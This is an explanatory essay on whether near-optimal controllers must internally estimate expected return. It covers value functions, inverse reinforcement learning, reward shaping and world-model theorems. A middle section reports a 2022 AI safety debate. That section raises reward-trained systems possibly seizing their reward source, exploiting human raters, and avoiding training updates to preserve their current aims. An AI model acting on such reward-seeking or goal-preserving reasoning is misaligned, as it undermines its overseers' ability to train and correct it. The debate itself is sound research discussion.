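# Whether near-optimal control in large or novel environments requires internal estimates of expected return

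## What the question asks and what would count as an estimate of return

A controller is anything that observes its surroundings and picks actions, such as a chess program, a robot, a rat in a maze, or a language model working through a task on a computer. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies controllers that learn by trial and feedback, scores them by reward, a number that arrives after each action. Many of its methods build controllers that estimate how much reward each option will bring and take the best one. Others adjust behaviour directly, and the finished controller may be no more than a complex mapping from situations to actions. Researchers disagree about whether a controller could do nearly as well as possible in a huge or unfamiliar environment without any such estimates, and part of the disagreement is about what having an estimate would mean.

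### A corridor with two exits

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. At each step it moves one square left or right. Stepping out of the corridor ends the run and earns 3 points at the left end or 8 at the right. No other move earns anything. The squares are the states, left and right are the actions, and the points are the reward.

The return is the total reward from now on, with later rewards discounted by a factor gamma for each step of delay. This example uses a gamma of one half, which discounts future rewards far more steeply than practitioners usually choose but keeps the arithmetic short. From square 2, the right exit is three moves away, so its 8 points are halved twice, to 2. The left exit is two moves away, so its 3 points are halved once, to 1.5. If the floor were slippery, the return would vary from run to run, and we would use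 the expected return, which is the average over possible runs weighted by their probabilities.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The best policy here goes left from square 1 and right from the other three. The value function V gives the expected return from each state when the robot follows a stated policy. Under the best policy, its values are 3, 2, 4 and 8. The action-value function Q gives the expected return from taking a particular action first and then following the policy, so at square 2 it is 1.5 for left and 2 for right. A robot that goes left at square 2 therefore loses half a point. This loss relative to the best possible policy is called regret, and a controller is near-optimal if its regret stays below some small stated amount.

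Values are always defined for a particular policy. If the robot flips a coin at every square to choose its direction, Q at square 2 is about 0.84 for left and 0.63 for right. Left is now the better first move because a robot that moves at random seldom reaches the 8 points quickly.

A model is anything that predicts which state and reward follow a given action. A robot with a model can search. From square 2, it can simulate both routes, compare their returns of 1.5 and 2, and go right. Another robot might go right because it has a table that pairs square 2 with "right" and contains no numerical values. An observer could not tell from the robots' movements alone which one was searching.

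### Why nobody can simply compute the answer

The classical way to find the best policy is value iteration. Start with any values at all, say zero everywhere. Then sweep through every state and replace its value with the best total available one step ahead:

V_new(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γ V_old(s′)]

Here P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R is the reward for that transition, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In the corridor, the first sweep gives 3, 0, 0, 8, since only the end squares are next to a reward. The second gives 3, 1.5, 4, 8. At this point the value of square 2 comes from the left exit, because the larger reward has spread back only as far as square 3. The third sweep gives 3, 2, 4, 8, and a fourth changes nothing. The policy then takes, in each state, the action with the highest one-step total under the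 final values (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

That procedure needs the transition probabilities, but Q-learning, a related method, does not. After each real move, it shifts Q(s,a) slightly towards the reward received plus gamma times the largest Q in the next state. A robot that has Q can choose without a model by taking the action with the largest Q in its current state.

Both methods use a table with one entry per state or per state and action, which becomes impractical in large environments. Backgammon has around 10^20 states, so a machine updating a billion of them every second would need more than three thousand years for a single sweep. Go has around 10^170 legal positions, and the observable universe has perhaps 10^80 atoms, so the table could not even be stored. A robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice.

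A controller in such an environment has to generalise, using the states it has met to act sensibly in states it hasn't. In current practice it usually does this with a neural network that has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. Adjusting the network to improve its output for one state changes its output for many others, and the proof that value iteration reaches the optimum does not cover this case. Bista (2026), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, says a standard pitfall is assuming that convergence results for tables carry over to neural networks.

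### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods skip the table and work on the network that picks the actions. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm is the simplest. The network plays out a run, and the algorithm then nudges its parameters so that each action it took becomes more likely, by an amount proportional to the return that followed:

change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

In this expression θ stands for the network's parameters, α is a small step size, G is the return that followed the action, and the last term is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more probable in state s. In the corridor, a run that goes straight from square 2 to the right exit pushes "right" up with strength 2, and a run straight to the left exit pushes "left" up with strength 1.5. Since both pushes are upwards, only the difference between them, accumulated over many runs, favours going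 right. The tutorial *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) describes the resulting updates as noisy and the learning as slow. REINFORCE is relevant to the present question because it measures G after the fact and nothing in it predicts a return.

The usual remedy is a critic, a second learned function that estimates V while the policy, or actor, chooses actions. Its estimates turn the raw return into an advantage, which is the reward received plus gamma times the critic's value for the next state, minus its value for the current state. A positive advantage means the step went better than the critic estimated. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, argues that a critic yields more reliable values than sampling many rewards would, and does so more efficiently. The book classes proximal policy optimization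 (PPO), a widely used method that also limits how far each update can move the policy, as an actor-critic method.

Even an accurate critic can mislead the coin-flipping robot at first. Under the random policy, a step left from square 2 has an advantage of about +0.11 and a step right about −0.11, so early training pushes the robot the wrong way there. Once the actor has learned to go right from squares 3 and 4, the critic's value for square 3 rises towards 4, the advantages at square 2 change sign, and the actor learns to go right from there too.

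Engineers often discard the critic after training and keep the actor, so a program can learn its skill from an estimate of return and then run without one. Some of the estimate may survive inside the actor, depending on the network. This is more likely when the actor and critic share their early layers, as they do in many designs. Some training schemes, including several for language models, have no critic. Evolutionary methods keep whole policies that score well, vary them at random and repeat, without using a value function at any stage. Finding a good policy therefore does not always require estimating value, but it is still an open question whether a good policy must contain such estimates.

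### The dispute over what reward does

In 2022 this became a subject of dispute among AI safety researchers. Many of them expected that a sufficiently capable system trained by reward would end up pursuing reward itself, for instance by seizing control of whatever provides it. Alex Turner argued against this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent could meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

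One of Turner's arguments is that the convergence theorems do not apply to realistic training. Value iteration carries a large reward back from any distance, so if a drug on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, the optimal policy after enough sweeps is to travel there and take it. But the guarantee holds only for a learner that tries everything, and Turner pointed out that a real agent that tried every action once would soon be dead. He also argued that reward shapes a policy without becoming its aim. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the binning, and those were about rubbish, not the button, so on Turner's account the robot has no particular reason to go after the button.

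Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, replied in a comment on the essay that if a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy of the form "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, and gradient descent should favour it over time. The two policies differ wherever the reward signal is an imperfect measure of the task, which in practice is nearly everywhere. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of human raters, arguing that if a model can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will mark highly, training will keep encountering cases where the two policies differ.

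Turner answered that an agent influences its own training data. He imagined one that has learned to seek raspberries, worth 1 point, and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it never goes for the blueberry, no update pulls it that way, and a reflective agent might stay away on purpose to keep its present aims. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to foresee how the blueberry would change it could also foresee the 100 points. The crux is how often, if ever, training exposes the policy to cases where reward and task diverge. Turner's maze example depends on such cases being rare and avoidable, but Finnveden's raters supply them constantly, which seems closer to how language models learn from human ratings.

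In a note added on 18 September 2023, Turner limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient training, including PPO and REINFORCE. This excludes systems that search with a model, where the program explicitly compares returns.

Even the narrower claim met an objection. In the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern used an example he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick. A network must choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If a simple network with no memory is trained by REINFORCE and then frozen, it keeps choosing left after the rewards are swapped. A recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, can be trained with the same algorithm and given the history of its rewards. After the swap it fails a few times, say five, and then changes to the right lever with its parameters still frozen. A model-free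 training method has therefore produced a controller that behaves as though it had a model. Gwern also gave a one-line rule that could replace the recurrent network, which is to repeat the last choice if the recorded rewards total more than five and otherwise switch. So a quick change of lever does not establish that a controller plans. But the rule does track how much reward the current lever has been giving and acts on it, so it contains a crude estimate of return even though it has no model.

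### Estimating return and wanting reward

Much of the 2022 exchange was about what trained systems want, which is a separate question from what they compute. De Font Reaulx distinguishes between reward as the signal that updates an agent and reward as what the agent is trying to obtain. Estimating return is different from both. A Go program that estimates its chance of winning is estimating return, but that gives no reason to think it would tamper with the scoreboard if it could. The rubbish robot might estimate the chance that a can ends up in the bin. During training, that estimate would rise and fall with expected return, so it counts here as an estimate of return whatever the robot is trying to obtain.

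If Christiano is right, capable systems contain estimates of return and act on them. Turner's argument, even if correct, leaves the question open, because it is about the goals that training instils. A policy that does not pursue reward might still rely on predictions of how well things will go.

### Recoverable, decodable and used estimates

A claim that a controller "has" an estimate of return can mean three things of increasing strength.

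An estimate is recoverable if an outsider could calculate it from the policy and facts about the environment. The four-word table (left, right, right, right) contains no numbers, but anyone who knows the corridor's layout and rewards can work out that it earns 2 from square 2. The facts about the environment are needed because doubling both rewards would double every return without changing the best policy. Mathematical proofs about optimal policies concern estimates in this sense, as do tests of whether a controller succeeds across many different goals. They show what information the behaviour carries, but not whether the controller ever computes it.

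An estimate is decodable if a simple fitted readout, called a probe, can extract it from the controller's internal activity. Researchers record the activity while the controller runs, fit the probe to the returns that followed, and check its predictions on runs not used to fit it. A probe can succeed even if the network does not itself represent return. Suppose the robot's network in the corridor has four internal units, one per square, each active only when the robot stands on its square. A weighted sum with weights 3, 2, 4 and 8 reproduces V perfectly, but the network represents only the robot's location, and the values come from the probe's weights. In a large environment a simple probe cannot memorise a value for each state, so its success there, particularly in states unlike those used to fit it, is better evidence that the network itself represents return.

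A controller uses an estimate if the estimate can be decoded and changing it from outside changes what the controller chooses. A robot that picks the larger entry in a Q table passes this test, because it turns left if we overwrite the 1.5 for "left" at square 2 with 2.5. So does AlphaGo, the Go program that searches ahead and, inside its simulations, selects the move with the highest action value plus a bonus for exploration. The test is harder to apply to a trained network. Changing the four location units will also change the robot's course, because it now acts as if it stood on another square. The intervention has to raise the estimate for one option without changing the network's other information, and the choice has to move towards that option.

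Some tests can give evidence of whether a controller uses estimates of return without examining its internals. An experimenter can remove the search from a program and measure how much worse it plays, or change what an outcome is worth and see whether the next choice changes before any new feedback arrives. The experimenter can also put the controller in unfamiliar situations. According to a table in Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, controllers that optimise when they choose can behave arbitrarily differently in new conditions, while trained networks stay within the limits of what they learned. This contrast is only a rough guide, since a network can learn to compare options internally, as the recurrent network with the levers may have done.

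## Working out what one optimal policy reveals about expected return

An outsider who knows the rewards and the transition probabilities can calculate the expected return of any policy, good or bad. The policy already settles what the controller does in each state, so the maximum in value iteration drops out and leaves a set of linear equations:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′)]

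There is one equation and one unknown for each state, and with gamma below one there is always exactly one solution. Q then follows by averaging over where each action leads:

Q(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′)]

For the best policy in the corridor, the equations are V₁ = 3, V₂ = ½V₃, V₃ = ½V₄ and V₄ = 8, and substitution gives the same 3, 2, 4 and 8 as value iteration. For the coin-flipping robot, they are V₁ = 1.5 + ¼V₂, V₂ = ¼V₁ + ¼V₃, V₃ = ¼V₂ + ¼V₄ and V₄ = 4 + ¼V₃. The solution is about 1.68, 0.74, 1.26 and 4.32. Half of V₁ is 0.84 and half of V₃ is 0.63, the same values as before for left and right at square 2. Nobody can write out the equations for Go, but an outsider with the rules and the policy can estimate a position's value by playing the policy from there a few thousand times and averaging the results.

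Recovering Q from a policy, the rewards and the transitions is weak evidence about a controller, because it works for every policy, even that of a broken robot that always turns left. When the policy is optimal, an outsider who has the rewards and transitions can compute the optimal Q by value iteration without seeing the policy, so the policy saves some computation but adds no information. What one optimal policy reveals therefore depends on whether the outsider lacks the rewards, the transitions or both.

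### Without the rewards

Suppose a controller in state s has two actions. Action a gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Action b gives no reward and leads to a second state, which gives a reward of r and then ends the run. With gamma at 0.9, Q is 1 for a and 0.9r for b, so b is optimal whenever r is at least about 1.11. An observer who sees the controller choose b, and knows everything except r, learns only that r is at least about 1.11, so Q for b could be 1.08 or 900. If the observer knows only that the controller is near-optimal, with a regret of at most 0.1, the threshold for r drops to 1.

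The same thing happens in larger problems. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* states their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. If the policy takes action a₁ everywhere, it is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

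(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix and R is the list of rewards. The product of the last two factors is V for the policy, the solution to the linear equations above. The condition therefore requires the policy's own action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. With m actions, each state contributes m − 1 inequalities and no equations for the level of V.

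A reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal. A reward that gives 1 whenever the controller does what a particular policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise, makes that policy optimal too. With gamma at 0.9 and no end to the run, V under that policy is 10 in every state. The same construction works for the worst policy for the corridor, so being optimal for some reward doesn't show that a policy is good. Ng and Russell chose among the candidate rewards by preferring small ones that make the best action beat the runner-up by a wide margin. Those preferences are reasonable, but they come from the analyst, and the policy provides no evidence for them.

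### Without the transitions

Now suppose the observer knows that r is 3 but not how reliably b works. If b reaches the second state with probability p and otherwise ends the run with no reward, Q for b is 2.7p. Choosing b is optimal when p is at least 0.37, so the observer can infer that Q for b is between 1 and 2.7. The policy again supplies only one inequality, the lower bound of 1. The range is narrower than before only because the known reward sets an upper bound.

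### Policies that choose by probability

A controller that sometimes picks the worse action can reveal more about expected return than an optimal one. For example, a softmax controller picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), so a higher temperature makes its choices more random. With r = 3, Q is 2.7 for b and 1 for a, so at a temperature of 1 the controller picks b about 85% of the time. The log-odds of b over a (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are then 1.7, which is the difference in Q. An observer who knows the temperature can calculate this difference from how often the controller picks each action.

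The observer still can't tell the overall level of Q. If a paid 10 and the second state paid 13, Q would be 10 and 11.7, and the controller would behave the same way. If the temperature is known, softmax choices reveal the advantage of each action, Q minus V. If it is unknown, they don't reveal even the size of the gap, since a difference of 17 at a temperature of 10 produces the same choices as a difference of 1.7 at a temperature of 1.

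Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved how far this goes. They consider controllers that maximise return plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to softmax choice with a slightly modified Q that counts the bonus. For any such policy with known transitions, discount and temperature λ, an observer can pick any function v of the states whatsoever and find exactly one reward that makes the policy optimal and v its value function:

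f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

They also give a count that makes the result unsurprising. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent constraints on them, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n unknowns, which are the values of the n states, so even a perfectly observed softmax policy is compatible with every value function.

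In the example, one choice of v gives a reward of 0 for a and an immediate reward of 6.2 for b, which then leads to a state with a reward of −5. Q is 0 for a and 6.2 − 4.5 = 1.7 for b. The controller still behaves the same way, but the second state, which looked like the reason for choosing b, now has a negative reward.

More observations help if they come from different conditions. Suppose a second softmax controller faces the same rewards with gamma at 0.5. Its Q-values are 1 and 1.5, so its log-odds are 0.5. The two controllers differ only in how heavily they discount the second state, so 1.7 − 0.5 = (0.9 − 0.5) × r, and r must be 3. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount rates, or two environments with sufficiently different transitions, generally determine the whole reward up to a single additive constant. That constant still affects the level of return. At a gamma of 0.9, adding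 1 to every reward adds 10 to every value. In the two-step example, even the difference between the two states' values remains undetermined, because no action leads back to s and the controllers' behavior therefore doesn't depend on its value.

Neural networks that choose actions also usually end in a softmax, but the gaps between their final scores equal differences in Q divided by a temperature only if training has pushed them towards that form, as training with a randomness bonus does. Plain REINFORCE keeps increasing the log-odds of the better action for as long as it runs, so a score gap of 1.7 may depend more on the length of training than on how much better the action is. Applying the formula to such a network therefore doesn't recover the advantages.

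### Why the level is always lost

The general reason is a result about changing rewards, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved for a practical purpose. Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, which practitioners call shaping, and the additions can change what the best policy is. A bonus for entering a room, for instance, teaches a robot to walk in and out of it. Ng and colleagues showed that one form of addition is safe. Assign any number Φ, a potential, to each state, with zero for states that end the run, and replace the reward with

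R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step now adds to the robot's reward the discounted potential of the state it enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Along any run these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The return from every course of action in a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so Q′ = Q − Φ, V′ = V − Φ, and the advantages don't change. For example, the change in rewards from 1 and 3 to 10 and 13 corresponds to potentials of −9 for s and −10 for the second state. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

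Setting the potential Φ equal to the optimal V makes it especially hard to infer foresight from behaviour. In the corridor, the best action in every square then gives a reward of 0, and the wrong one gives −2, −0.5, −3 and −6 in squares 1 to 4. The optimal V under these new rewards is zero everywhere, and a robot that maximizes only its next reward makes the same moves as one that looks three steps ahead under the original rewards. Cao and colleagues note that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume a short-sighted controller like this. Watching the robot in one environment can't show that the assumption is wrong.

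Watching the controller learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential, Φ, added to its Q-values. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. Yet their Q-values differ in every state by Φ, which can be arbitrarily large. So even a controller that chooses actions by consulting Q can hold values far from the expected return, and the error is harmless as long as it is the same for all actions in a state.

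### A classification of what can be recovered

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) considers the kinds of data an observer might have and proves, for each, which changes to the reward the observer can't detect. It assumes a finite environment with known transitions and unlimited data. The table lists the cases that bear on expected return, and the last column gives the implications for V and Q.

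| What the observer has | Changes of reward it can't detect | What it fixes about expected return |
|---|---|---|
| The Q-function of a known policy | Moving an action's reward between its possible next states, with the same average | All of it, in this environment |
| A softmax policy with known temperature | The same, plus any potential shaping | Differences between actions, with no level |
| An optimal policy that uses every tied action | The same, plus any change in how much worse the other actions are | Which actions are best |
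| The total return of every possible run from the starting states | Shaping with zero potential at the starting states, and any change to moves the controller can never make | The level at the starting states |
| Noisy comparisons between such runs, with errors likelier when returns are close | The same, except that the potential at the starting states may be any shared number | Differences between starting states, with no level |

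The third row has the most bearing on near-optimal control. Skalse and colleagues describe its changes with a function Ψ over states that acts as a new value function. The observer can choose any Ψ, give each optimal action the reward that makes its return equal Ψ, and give every other action any reward that makes its return lower. The optimal policy therefore determines neither the level of expected return nor the gaps between optimal and other actions. An imperfect softmax controller reveals the gaps because it makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more return, but a perfect controller makes no mistakes from which to infer them.

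Even the exact Q-function in the first row guarantees nothing about returns in a new environment, at least where the transitions have changed. Suppose reward depends on the state an action leads to, and in the training environment b always leads to the second state. Q then contains no information about what b would earn if it led somewhere else. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every state and action whose transitions change in a new environment, a reward that fits the old Q perfectly can imply any expected reward. The result requires reward to depend on the next state, because Q determines any reward that depends only on the current state and action.

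All five rows also assume that the controller is of the stated type. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrators are rarely optimal or exactly softmax, and the same is true of most trained networks.

### A controller made of one number

Engineers encountered this problem long before it had a name in reinforcement learning. Let x be a machine's distance from its target and u the push applied at each step, so that the next distance is x′ = x + u. Each step costs x² + u², and the controller should minimise the total undiscounted cost. This is the simplest case of the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering. The expected return is the negative of the cost-to-go, which is the total cost from the current step onward.

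If the cost-to-go has the form Px², the controller minimises u² + P(x + u)², and setting the derivative to zero gives u = −P/(1 + P) × x. Substituting this into the total cost gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² − P − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is about 1.618. The best control is therefore u = −0.618x, and the cost-to-go is 1.618x². If every cost is ten times larger, the cost-to-go becomes 16.18x² but the best control is still u = −0.618x.

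A circuit that multiplies a sensor reading by −0.618 is an optimal controller for this problem at every distance, including ones its builder never tried. The circuit needs no estimate of cost, but the engineer who chose 0.618 needed an estimate, or at least an equation for the cost.

Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could infer the cost from the control, and Cao and colleagues credit him with the earliest version of the identification problem. For this machine, the answer depends on which costs the observer considers. If the cost has the form qx² + ρu² with positive weights, a rule u = −kx is optimal only when k lies between 0 and 1, and then q/ρ must equal k²/(1 − k). For k = 0.618 the ratio is 1, so the observer recovers the cost up to scale. A rule with k = 1.5, which overshoots the target and comes back, isn't optimal for any cost of that form.

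Optimality is a meaningful constraint here only because the form of the cost is restricted. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the quadratic cost may include a term in x times u, every linear rule that responds only to the current state is optimal for some such cost. The overshooting rule, for example, is optimal for the cost (u + 1.5x)². This cost is zero whenever the controller follows the rule, so the cost-to-go is zero from every distance.

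### How many bits a policy carries

The information in these inequalities can also be measured in bits. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an observer who knows the reward for each state but nothing about the transitions, and who treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. With n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal gives this observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the transitions. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, whether the policy maximizes discounted, finite-horizon or long-run average reward.

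Most of the proof is a symmetry argument. If two policies differ only in one state, where the first chooses a and the second b, then swapping what a and b do in that state turns every environment where the first policy is best into one where the second is. The swap can be undone, so the two sets of environments have equal volume. The same reasoning covers any pair of policies. Ties take up no volume, so the mⁿ possible policies divide the space of environments into mⁿ equal parts, and learning the best policy tells us which part contains the environment.

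With n = 4 states and m = 2 actions, an optimal policy gives the observer n log₂ m = 4 bits about the environment, equivalent to four yes-or-no answers. The environment has 24 independent, continuous transition probabilities, three for each of the eight combinations of state and action. Storing the policy as a list of actions also takes exactly n log₂ m bits, so the result is compatible with a controller that stores only that list. Harwood and colleagues say that they make no claim about the form an internal model must take. Someone who found the list without being told that it was optimal would learn nothing about the environment from it.

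The assumptions also fit small environments better than large ones. They make every policy equally likely to be the best one, so on average no description of the optimal policy can be shorter than the full list. In an environment with as many states as backgammon, a typical optimal policy would then be too large for any network that could be built. Networks do play backgammon well, because similar positions call for similar moves, and the assumptions leave out this regularity. For other starting beliefs, Harwood and colleagues show that n log₂ m is an upper limit. Their result also requires exact optimality and a deterministic policy without memory, and they leave near-optimal policies to future work. A controller that succeeds at many different goals can reveal far more about its environment, since each goal adds its own inequalities.

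### What recovery can't establish

An optimal policy determines Q only together with the rewards and transitions, so the policy "contains" Q only if we count the rewards and transitions as part of it. Even then, it doesn't follow that the controller must represent Q.

The fact that behaviour doesn't identify the level of V is also no evidence that the controller lacks an estimate of it. The robot that searches the corridor has such an estimate, but we can't tell that from its moves.

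A spring pulls a weight back in proportion to its stretch, which is a linear rule of the kind Kreindler and Jameson studied. An engineer could find a quadratic cost for which the spring's pull is optimal and calculate the cost-to-go from any position as precisely as needed, but the spring does none of this calculation.

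## Testing whether success on many goals forces a model of outcomes

A spring always pulls a weight back to the same place. An observer can learn more from a controller that accepts different goals, because each new goal makes it choose between different options. The strongest formal arguments that competence requires knowledge of outcomes rely on this. If a controller does well on enough different goals, an observer can infer from its choices how its environment works.

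### Older theorems about regulators

The idea goes back to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator whose actions, combined with events in a system, determine an outcome. They called the regulator optimal when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by entropy. If the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, it could lower the entropy by producing the more common outcome more often, so it isn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. The simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state.

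That is all "model" means in the theorem, so the corridor table (left, right, right, right) would qualify. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that such a table could even list the same action for every state. Conant and Ashby conceded that an optimal regulator may not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex. The essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says their paper has perhaps the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a later version of the theorem, that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer need not do so, and a simpler interpretation may work as well.

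The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the mid-1970s, does constrain what is inside the controller. The machine from the last section uses the rule u = −0.618x. If an outside force adds a constant push of 1 per step, the machine settles at a distance of 1.618 from the target, where its correction cancels the push. An engineer can remove this error by adding a running total z of all past distances and using u = −0.618x − 0.2z. The machine then settles on target with z = 5, and the −0.2z term supplies the constant −1 that cancels the push. Francis and Wonham showed that any controller that removes such errors robustly must contain a part that can generate the disturbance by itself, as the running total does here.

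Robustness here means that the controller still works after small changes to the system. *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* explains that this kind of condition is needed because a device that always outputs zero has no error and no model. The principle also assumes that the controller stops reacting once it is on target, and *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) notes that this fails when noise keeps disturbing the system. Nonlinear systems need further conditions, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) lists. Even when all these conditions hold, the running total models the push and does not predict cost or return.

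### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace reward with goals. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't randomise its actions. A simple goal is to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences or offered as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

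The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. Its regret on each goal is therefore at most δ times the best possible probability of success.

Suppose a robot's building has a sticking door that opens on 35% of pushes and then swings shut. An outsider who doesn't know this rate gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. In the "few" plan, the robot turns left, then pushes the door 20 times, and the door must open at most k times. In the "many" plan, it turns right, then pushes the door 20 times, and the door must open more than k times. The first turn only commits the robot to a plan. Because the goal has no deadline and the robot can always get back to the door, its best chance of success under each plan depends only on the 35% rate for a given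 k. The outsider repeats this for each k and watches which way the robot turns.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Best plan | Plans allowed at δ = 0.2 | Plans allowed at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | many | many | many |
| 6 | 0.417 | many | many | few or many |
| 7 | 0.601 | few | few | few or many |
| 8 | 0.762 | few | few | few |

A perfect robot first chooses the "few" plan at k = 7, the median number of openings. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability as (k − ½)/20, which gives 0.325. A robot with a δ of 0.2 also has to switch at k = 7. With a δ of 0.5, it may switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could range from 0.275 to 0.375. Repeating the questions for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition table.

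Their theorem bounds the error of the estimate P̂ for any such agent:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal of twenty pushes has depth 41, because each push counts as two steps and the opening turn adds one. With δ = 0.2, the bound at that depth is 0.12, well above the actual error of 0.025. At depth 4,001, the bound is 0.012.

The bound shrinks with depth even for very poor agents. Suppose the robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 2,000 pushes. The number of openings is almost always close to 700, so for most values of k one plan is nearly certain to succeed and the other nearly certain to fail. The robot can choose the wrong plan only when k is within about 29 of 700, so its choices determine the probability to within about 0.015. However, few controllers could keep even a tenth of the best success rate on every goal of that length.

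The probabilities of rare events are much harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 41 is 0.007 even if the agent is perfect, so the estimate could be zero or several times too large. If that transition carries a penalty of 1,000 points, the outsider's estimate of expected return could be wrong by several points.

Richens and colleagues also consider agents that are optimal for every goal they must achieve with their next move but have no competence beyond that. They prove that such an agent's policy cannot be used to bound any transition probability. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. The door questions avoid this problem because the robot's success depends on how many times the door opens, even if its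 actions don't affect the door. The length of the goals matters here, not how far ahead the agent looks, since an agent that looks one step ahead and consults a table of long-run values can be competent at long goals.

They tried the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned a model of the environment from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and planned with it, but the procedure used only the agents' choices. With goals of depth 600, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the agents with the least experience and 0.031 for those with the most. For the least experienced agents, the error hardly fell beyond depth 50, probably because the procedure was already recovering their inaccurate models accurately. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still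 accurate when average regret was low. Because these agents were built to learn a model, the experiment shows that the extraction works, but not whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomise. For these agents, δ must be below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin at every question already gets at least half the best success rate. Randomising also makes the switch harder to locate. At k = 7, a robot that always chose the many plan would succeed 40% of the time against a best possible 60%, which a δ of 0.2 rules out. A robot that chose it 55% of the time would succeed 49% of the time, which is allowed. With a δ of 0.2, the outsider's estimate could therefore be 0.25,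 0.30 or 0.35, depending on where they place the switch.

More surprisingly, Cifuentes proved that the result holds when the agent can't fully observe the state, even if every state looks the same to it. The test goals have no deadline, so after its first turn the robot can do as well as possible by wandering at random, since it will eventually push the door 20 times. It needs to know how often the door opens only to choose that first turn, and it may succeed without being able to tell that it has.

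Cifuentes notes that an optimal agent may not need the transition probabilities if the goals concern what it observes instead of the true states. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false.

Cifuentes uses simpler goals to partly answer the objection that the door questions are barely disguised requests for a probability, and that no ordinary task looks like "at most seven openings in 20 pushes". If the robot can aim for either one opening on one push or two failures in a row, the chances are 0.35 and 0.65² ≈ 0.42, so a perfect robot chooses the failures. If the alternative is three failures in a row, with a chance of 0.27, it chooses the opening. Those two choices place the probability between 0.318 and 0.382. With longer runs of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, and the goals never have more than two alternatives.

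### Bets and memory

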